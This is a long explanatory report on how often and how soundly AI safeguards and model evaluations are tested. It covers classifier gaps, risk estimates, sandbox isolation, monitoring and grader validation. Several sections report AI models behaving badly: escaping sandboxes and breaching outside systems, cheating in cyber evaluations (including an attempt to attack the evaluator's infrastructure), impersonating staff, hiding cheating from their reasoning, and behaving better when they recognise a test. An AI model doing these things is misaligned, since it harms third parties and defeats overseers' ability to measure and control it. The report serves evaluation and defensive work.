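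- A new model version, because refusal training may work less well on it and because it may be capable of more dangerous help.
- A changed classifier, including a new threshold for blocking or a longer list of exempt customers.
- New tools or new access. An assistant that can order laboratory supplies can do harm that a chat assistant cannot, and a new group of users may reach the model by a route that bypasses the classifier.
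- A newly published jailbreak, which the red team should try on the live product.
- An incident, at the same company or at another one with similar systems.

An incident at one company can point to a fault that several companies share. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own model evaluations on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure in its tests, and found similar incidents. These dates come from a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Casar complains that Anthropic has given no sign that its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

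Small changes are harder to deal with, since twenty minor updates can alter a system as much as one major release. Anthropic's October 2024 policy addressed this with two limits, according to the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The time limit catches gradual changes that include no single obvious event.

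A developer can rerun the 500 fixed requests with little effort after each change. It can save the red team for larger changes, since no developer can repeat thousands of hours of red-teaming every time.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a company tests at regular intervals of length T, and a fault arises at a random time t after the latest test. The next test finds it after a further T − t. All values of t between 0 and T are equally likely, so the average time for which the fault stays hidden is:

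(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2

This assumes that the next test is certain to catch the fault. If each test catches it with probability d, independently of the others, the company needs on average (1 − d)/d more tests after the first one. The average then becomes:

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

With the 60 percent detection rate from the earlier example, this comes to about 1.17T, more than twice as long as with a perfect test.

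| Interval between tests | Average time hidden, perfect test | Average time hidden, 60 percent detection rate | Chance that a perfect test catches a fault lasting two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 26 weeks | 61 weeks | 4 percent |
| One quarter | 6.5 weeks | 15 weeks | 15 percent |
| One week | 3.5 days | 8 days | 100 percent |

The figures for the imperfect test assume that each repetition has an independent chance of detecting the fault. If a test cannot detect a certain kind of fault at all, d is zero, and running it weekly instead of yearly makes no difference.

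Choosing test dates at random prevents staff from preparing for a known date, but it slightly delays the detection of faults. If auditors pick one random day in each quarter, the average time before a perfect test detects a fault rises from T/2 to 7T/12, or from 6.5 weeks to about 7.6. The average rises because some gaps between tests are now longer than a quarter, and a fault is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one.

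Changes cause many faults. If they cause 80 percent of faults, and the company runs a perfect test immediately after every change, only the other 20 percent go undetected until the next scheduled test. With quarterly testing, the average time a fault goes undetected then falls from 6.5 weeks to 1.3. But this works only if the company knows about each change and tests the part of the system it affects.

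### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that one of the company's safety measures had been missing from part of its operations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account and quotes the report.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so exchanges that should have raised an alarm never reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside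 vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about.

Testing the classifier more often on the public product would not have helped. A team could have sent its 500 requests there every week for eleven months, and the classifier would have correctly passed every time. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections while the gap was still open. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the report did not treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk.

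A much simpler test could have found the fault on the first day. A tester sends a plainly forbidden request through every route by which customers, employees and contractors reach the model, and checks that the classifier blocks it and the log records it. The T/2 formula doesn't apply here, because the fault was present from the start and the company had no test that covered this route. Staff could also have compared the number of alarms with the amount of traffic. Red teamers were sending harmful biological requests over the same platforms, so a complete absence of alarms should have looked strange.

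After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

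That conclusion depends on how many harmful exchanges Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would help, but by the rule of three, finding no harmful ones in a sample of 3,000 would still be consistent with up to 133,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. Results from a search model with a known detection rate would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic also concluded that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French press account, gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible.

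In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a shorter failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Even a perfect test, run quarterly, would have had only a 15 percent chance of falling within those two weeks, so a channel for outside reports can be more useful than an extra round of scheduled tests.

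### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

How often a company should test depends on how quickly a failed safeguard leads to harm. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, published in May 2025, offers a way to calculate this. Its "uplift model" converts the red team's curves, which plot effort against success, into expected damage per year.

Experts first estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a successful attempt does (D), how long attackers are willing to work on it, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. If f(t) is the distribution of the time invested and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, then:

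risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant, for the unprotected assistant and for the protected one. Experts supply p(t) for the first two, with help from tests of the model's capabilities. For the protected assistant, the developer uses the red team's results. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day, and E(r) the number of days it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Then:

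p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker gets the same help and makes the same progress, but has to spend E(r) extra days getting around the safeguards. Some attackers will give up before they get far enough.

Suppose that there are 20 attempts a year, and that evading the safeguards takes twice as long as the work itself. Someone who invests 90 days then gets only as far as 30 days with the unprotected assistant would take them. With invented success rates, the calculation looks like this:

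| Time the attacker invests | Share of attackers | Success without assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 60 percent | 0 | 1 percent | 0 |
| 90 days | 30 percent | 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| 180 days | 10 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

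The unprotected assistant would add 0.55 successful attacks per year, and the protected one adds 0.05. The developer can multiply each rate by the damage per attack and compare the result with its risk threshold.

The estimate in this example is also sensitive to how quickly attackers can evade the safeguards. Suppose a new technique halves the time needed, and the unprotected assistant gives success rates of 0.2, 2 and 5 percent after 15, 45 and 90 days. The added risk then rises from 0.05 to about 0.17 attacks per year. A red team half as fast as real attackers would cause an error of the same size.

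Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose them all to overestimate the risk. For example, the model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. A real attacker might skip the questions that the classifier blocks and look up the answers elsewhere. Choosing cautious values everywhere may also lead to alarms over systems that pose little risk. Still, a developer who declares that two months of red-team effort is enough is also making assumptions about attackers, and using the model at least opens those assumptions to criticism.

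### Keeping the estimate current

After release, the hypothetical developer keeps the red team working, for months if necessary. The team searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker might, and has the resources to buy them. Each new result changes the curve of effort against success, and the developer recalculates the risk. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing partly because a developer that tests only periodically must extrapolate the curve between tests, which is hard to do reliably.

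The developer also commits to correcting the deployment within one month of learning that the risk is heading above the threshold. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The paper describes the one-month period as arbitrary, but shows how to check whether it is short enough. In a simulation, novices start attempts at different times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With the example's parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because the novices still need time to finish their attempts.

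The correction takes one of those three months, so the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak. Quarterly tests are too infrequent for this. Even if they were perfect, they would find the jailbreak after a month and a half on average, but a third of jailbreaks would stay hidden for more than two months. A perfect test therefore has to run at least every two months. If each test has an independent 60 percent chance of finding the jailbreak, testing about every two weeks allows four tests in two months and gives a 97 percent chance of finding it in time.

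The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. That assumption is doubtful if the jailbreak becomes famous, and a surge of new attempts would shorten the three months. The argument also works only for harms that take long to prepare. If an attacker could do large-scale damage within a few days of finding a jailbreak, a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave that case for future work.

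### Anthropic's reporting schedule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the company's publicly deployed models and its riskier internal ones as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic uses the full time allowed, a change made the day after the coverage date may not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months.

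Anthropic's models change faster than that. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. By April it had Mythos Preview. The August Risk Report, which covers the period up to July 15, focused on Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic does not plan to release. If a new leading model appears every two or three months, an annual test will miss most of them. Even a quarterly test that caught every fault would leave the average fault undetected for at least half of a model's time as the leading model.

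The policy therefore adds reports outside the regular cycle. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what is significant.

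Outside review takes longer still. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* appeared on October 20, 97 days after the report's coverage date. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not a new test of the models. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safety measures work.

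Anthropic tests its classifiers more frequently, through red-teaming and bug bounties. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it has built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Anthropic wanted its internal methods to find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined, and in October it said they had. If the company's own assessment is right, it could repeat a demanding search after every change to a classifier without recruiting hundreds of people each time.

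Neither of the policy's two triggers for an extra report covers a safeguard that stops working. Both depend on what a model can do or how much risk it poses, and Anthropic generally reports changes in its protections in the next regular Risk Report. The classifier gap on the feedback platforms ended in April 2026, but Anthropic first described it in a Risk Report on August 14, about four months later. Other developers that might have had the same fault could have used that time to check their own systems.

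## Running a test under the right conditions

A test run on schedule can still mislead if it is set up wrongly. Before the first trial, evaluators need to settle which version of the system they will test, which safeguards will be on, and what tools and compute budget the system will have. They also need to check that the environment is isolated and the task is solvable, and tell the model what is off limits. They then need to monitor the run and keep records.

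Much of the guidance on test conditions comes from cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack, because models attacked real systems during several of these tests in 2026. That August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. Anthropic says these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If an agent goes outside the permitted limits once in 10,000 runs on average, the chance of it happening at least once in 5,000 runs is 39 percent.

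### Version, safeguards and budget

If the version changes during a test, the score combines results from different systems. Suppose the classifier in the running example blocks all of the first 300 requests, and then an update raises its failure rate to 2 percent. The remaining 200 requests will produce about four failures, which is under the limit of five. The classifier passes, even though the version that customers will get fails at twice the permitted rate.

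A capability test needs to run with the safeguards off, as in the tests of the pre-mitigation assistant described earlier, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most a model can do.

A result obtained this way is easy to misread unless the evaluators state the conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, where models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported that the models' safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the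 released versions. AISI also reported that the network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond to alarms, its software lacked recent patches, and AISI had turned off one Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation.

The compute budget alone can determine whether a model passes a test. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures, and readers might have concluded that the model could not reliably break into such a network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, so the same limit would have exaggerated the difference between the two models. AISI has found more generally that raising the compute limit changes both how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast AI capabilities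 appear to be advancing. A failure is therefore evidence only about what the model can do with the budget and tools the evaluators allowed.

### Verifying isolation

By default, Anthropic runs cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API (the interface through which software uses the model), and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Otherwise, an agent may attack a real company, as happened when a testing partner mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet.

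Poor isolation can also distort the score. An agent with an unintended connection may look up the answer instead of working it out. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped a stage the test was supposed to include.

A sandbox can have flaws that its builders don't know about, so reading the configuration is not enough. Anthropic wants evaluators to let the model under test look for these flaws before the evaluation. The model analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It does this under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends probing at length, because a brief attempt is a weak check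 for an evaluation that may consist of thousands of runs.

OpenAI's experience suggests that this is worth the effort. After its models escaped a sandbox in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company cut most of the connections between its training environments and the internet, keeping a few for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one that gave limited internet access. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, some models escaped by combining several bugs in the virtual machines that contained them, and others passed messages between supposedly isolated machines by manipulating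 the timing of the hardware.

A failed escape attempt shows only that a particular model, with a particular budget, found no way out, so the test needs to be repeated with stronger models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company uses teams of its strongest models to continuously attack its own containment.

Evaluators should also prepare for a breach. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown. An untested shutdown may fail when an agent is already attacking someone.

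Cutting the connection has a cost, however, because real attackers use the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it against real people and organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that it has made all three:

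- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of evaluations while they run
- a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments

AISI was then able to resume most of its evaluations, but it describes this as only the first phase of the work.

InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek press account, describes an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The letter asks organisations to keep models with hacking abilities offline by default. But an offline test will probably underestimate an attacker who can look up a newly published software flaw. One compromise is to give the model a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI now does in training, so it can search without reaching anyone's live systems. When a test of a pre-release model needs the real internet, Anthropic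 works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

### Solvable tasks and stated limits

A broken task lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model. If 10 of 50 tasks are impossible, a model that solves 90 percent of the others will score 72 percent overall. Broken tasks also make misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic has observed that when a target is offline or a challenge can't be completed, agents often look for other ways to finish, which may take them outside the intended scope. Evaluators should therefore confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle.

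A person or a script can show that a task is solvable by completing it from the agent's starting position with the agent's tools. This doesn't work for a test like Zero Energy, which has no planted route to the goal and therefore no known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there are informative mainly because two other models succeeded. If all three had failed, AISI could not have told from the scores alone whether the network was too hard for them or impossible to break into.

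Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. The limits should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies but the claim becomes false. In the incidents that led to these practices, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to question whether the systems it found were real.

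If evaluators don't tell an agent what it is prohibited from doing, they will struggle to interpret a violation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. An agent that attacks a stranger's computer under those conditions has still done something dangerous, but it hasn't disobeyed an explicit rule, so it may need a different correction from an agent that has.

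Stating the limits doesn't enforce them. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026), writing about its own incident, likewise argues that the test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Monitoring the run and keeping records

Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the run. The monitor can be another model or a set of rules, and it needs information about the scope of the exercise. When it detects a violation, it should alert a person and end the run. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review after the run can correct the score but comes too late to stop an attack.

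OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system to find out how much time live monitoring would have gained. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but a new case in September is better evidence because OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face incident when it built the system. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured server. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

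Evaluators need to decide before the test how to count runs that a monitor stops. If the monitor stops 20 of 1,000 runs because the agent broke the rules, the agent's violation rate is at least 2 percent. Dropping those runs as incomplete would reduce the measured rate to zero and produce a false pass.

Tests outside cybersecurity also need this. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated staff. The agents were in an outside alignment evaluation, which tests whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's August practices apply only to cyber-related evaluations, though the company plans to extend them.

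The records should show which version and configuration each run used, who approved it and what changed between runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, describes an evaluator that discovers after three months that it configured the environment incorrectly. Without records, it can't tell its customers which results are affected, so they have to distrust all of them. In 2026, several customers of one evaluator disclosed incidents that turned out to involve the same faulty scenario. Complete transcripts also let people search for problems that nobody was looking for at the time, as Anthropic did when it went back through more than 141,000 runs.

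### Cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations

Even a well-prepared test can give the wrong result if the model takes a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that models had tried to cheat in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although nobody had prompted them to. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, by breaking into a simulated system. Hacking is part of the task, but the model may only attack certain targets and must follow certain rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is either out of scope or explicitly forbidden, and also serves to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

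AISI used a language model to review each run's reasoning and actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- |
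| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 percent |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 17 percent if the runs are independent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not. The intervals would be wider if the runs included repeats of the same tasks, as explained earlier for clustered cases. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. If the monitor caught 80 percent of cheating and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 14.1 percent would mean a true rate of about 17.6 percent.

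Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems that weren't the target, including the one the model was running on. The most striking attempt came in a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, setting off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

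More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter a great deal. However, a stronger model's cheating may be harder to detect or more harmful, so the same rate of cheating could become a bigger problem.

Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable way to find cheating, because they didn't consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their chain of thought was not much more reliable. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, wrote none for 87 percent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40 percent of its cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

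A model that cheats on a test without being noticed looks more capable than it is. AISI therefore has people read transcripts for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts takes time, which may be scarce shortly before a release. Cheating can also make a result unusable, and AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

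### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a safety test, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. In a capability test, it may do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Suppose the unprotected assistant in the running example could help with 400 of the 500 requests but helps with only three because it has recognised the test. The developer may then conclude that the assistant can't do serious harm and release it with weak safeguards.

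Needham and colleagues measured how well models tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, collected from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The human comparison group reached 0.92. Both people and models did better on agent runs than on chats.

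If the model's ratings follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 means that it can recognise about 53 percent of tests while mistaking 10 percent of real conversations for tests. Now suppose that a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of runs it takes to be real and in 0.5 percent of those it takes to be tests:

rate in the test = 0.47 × 10% + 0.53 × 0.5% ≈ 5%

rate in real use = 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 0.5% ≈ 9%

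The measured rate would be only a little over half the real rate. If the model recognised 99 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to about 0.6 percent while the real rate stayed the same. Running more trials would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

Models can become more likely to recognise tests during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the share of test runs in which a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over part of one training run. Such figures count only what the model writes down. Models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so they may also recognise a test without mentioning it. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues also describes models as increasingly able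 to distinguish tests from real use.

A test environment can contain many clues. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. AISI had blocked all outside access except the connection to language models, but the agent still identified the institute by name, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed part of the timeline of AISI's research. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates. Evaluators can remove these, but other clues come from making the test safe and clear. A model can infer from a list of permitted targets that somebody has set up an exercise, and a simulated company with no real users doesn't look much like a real one.

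### Allowing for a model that acts strategically

Some researchers argue that a safety test has to allow for a model that acts strategically. If a model has a goal its developer would not accept, and it expects a bad result to lead to retraining or a cancelled release, it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. A safe model would also behave well, so passing the test doesn't distinguish the two. The test's detection rate for this kind of failure is therefore close to zero, and even a very large number of clean trials provides almost no evidence that the failure is absent.

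A model could pass tests without recognising every one of them, by behaving well whenever it is unsure and misbehaving only when it has strong evidence that it is in real use. Failures would then be rare in deployment too, but they might be concentrated in the situations that evaluators find hardest to imitate, such as work with live access to a company's systems.

However, a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The tasks in AISI's cyber evaluations are obviously exercises with a hidden flag, yet every model still tried to cheat in some runs. A model that thinks nothing is real may even take risks that it would avoid elsewhere, so a failure in a test can also be misleading. According to Anthropic's preliminary analysis of its incidents, the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them go on believing the environment was simulated.

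The dispute is therefore partly about how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, which evaluators can try to measure. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured it by altering models' reasoning. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were less aware. In that study, some of the models' good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

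Evaluators without access to a model's reasoning can run the same cases in two versions, one as realistic as possible and one with obvious signs of a test. If the model breaks the rules in 4 percent of the realistic runs and 1 percent of the others, detecting a test probably changes its behaviour, and the rate in real use may be higher than 4 percent. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because they could mean that detecting a test doesn't change the model's behaviour or that the model detected the test in both versions.

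XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both examined the incident in AISI's July test and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on awareness of a test may disappear once the model is working for customers.

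## Checking the graders that score the results

After a test run, a grader decides which replies count as failures, and its mistakes can change the verdict. In the running example, the classifier passes if no more than five of 500 replies gave real help. A grader that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies would flag about ten of the 500 even with a perfect classifier, which would therefore fail about 93 percent of the time. If the grader instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful replies, a classifier that let eight through would pass about 86 percent of the time.

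### Rules, people and language models

A rule-based grader follows a fixed procedure, such as comparing an answer with a stored one or searching a reply for phrases like "I can't help". Rule-based graders cost little to run and always give the same verdict on the same text, but that verdict can be wrong every time. Some coding benchmarks, for example, have faulty test cases that reject correct programs. Rules are also unreliable on free text, because a reply may open with an apology and then give full instructions, or open with "Sure, here's how" and contain nothing useful.

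People can judge the substance of a reply, but they are slow and expensive, and few can assess a laboratory protocol. Evaluators therefore increasingly use language models as graders, also called autograders or judges. The grader receives the request, the reply and a set of instructions, and returns a label or a score. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists some known biases of these graders, which tend to favour longer replies, replies from models of their own family, and replies with a certain style or certain keywords. AISI concludes that evaluators need to check a grader on the specific task they want to use it for.

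Researchers at FAR.AI, which tests how easily jailbreaks get past the safeguards of leading models, describe a typical setup in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how many of the harmful details on a prepared list it contains. The grader flags a reply only if it scores at least 0.75 on the first two measures and 0.5 on the third. Requiring all three reduces false alarms, but the grader will miss a harmful reply if it wrongly scores it below the threshold on any one measure.

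### Comparing the grader with people

To check a grader, evaluators have people label a sample of replies and compare the grader's verdicts with those labels. At FAR.AI, five members of the red team first labelled the same ten replies, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. They then divided 600 replies among themselves, and a second person labelled 120 of these to measure how well people agree with each other.

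Cohen's kappa is a common measure of this agreement. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If each rater calls half of the replies harmful, they will agree on 50 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of 0.8. If each calls only 3 percent harmful, they will agree on about 94 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 95 percent gives a kappa of 0.14. FAR.AI's labellers reached a kappa of 0.80.

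The comparison with the grader came out as follows:

| | Grader flagged | Grader passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, according to people | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| Harmless, according to people | 8 | 346 | 354 |
| Total | 196 | 404 | 600 |

The grader flagged 188 of 246 harmful replies (a sensitivity of 76.4 percent) and correctly passed 346 of 354 harmless ones (a specificity of 97.7 percent). It missed almost a quarter of the harmful replies even though it agreed with people on 89 percent of all replies. The share of harmful replies it missed ranged from 11 percent in cybersecurity to 33 percent in biology.

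Human labels contain errors too, so Timm and colleagues had reviewers relabel the 84 replies on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, without showing them either verdict. This changed 18 labels and reduced the share of harmful replies that the grader missed from 28.5 to 23.6 percent. However, nobody relabelled the 516 replies on which the grader and the labeller had agreed, so the review could not correct labels that wrongly counted in the grader's favour.

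The choice of sample may also have made the grader's sensitivity look too high. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models in the sample that often gave in to jailbreaks, the team drew about equal numbers of flagged and passed replies. People judged 58 of the 206 passed replies (28 percent) to be harmful. In a full test, passed replies may far outnumber flagged ones. If the grader flagged only 20 percent of all replies, and its flags and passes were each right as often as in the sample, its sensitivity would be about 46 percent. Evaluators who sample this way need to weight the two groups by their shares of the full test, as with any stratified sample. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't change the ranking of the models.

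A validation also goes out of date. Evaluators need to repeat it when they change the grader or its instructions, or use the grader on a new model or a new kind of attack. New instructions may not have the intended effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language-model judges and found that they mostly kept to their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they had learned in training. A developer that tightens its usage policy and adds the new text to the grader's prompt may therefore still get scores based on something like the old policy.

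Running the same grader twice does not validate it, because a grader can be consistently wrong. According to *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), every small grader in one experiment (7 to 9 billion parameters) undercounted harmful compliance. On one set of replies they found none, although people and larger judges found a substantial amount. Counting how often a grader uses each label takes almost no effort and would have exposed this problem.

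### Correcting a failure rate for grader error

Evaluators who know a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the failure rate that it reports. A flagged reply is either a harmful one that the grader caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

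*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders.

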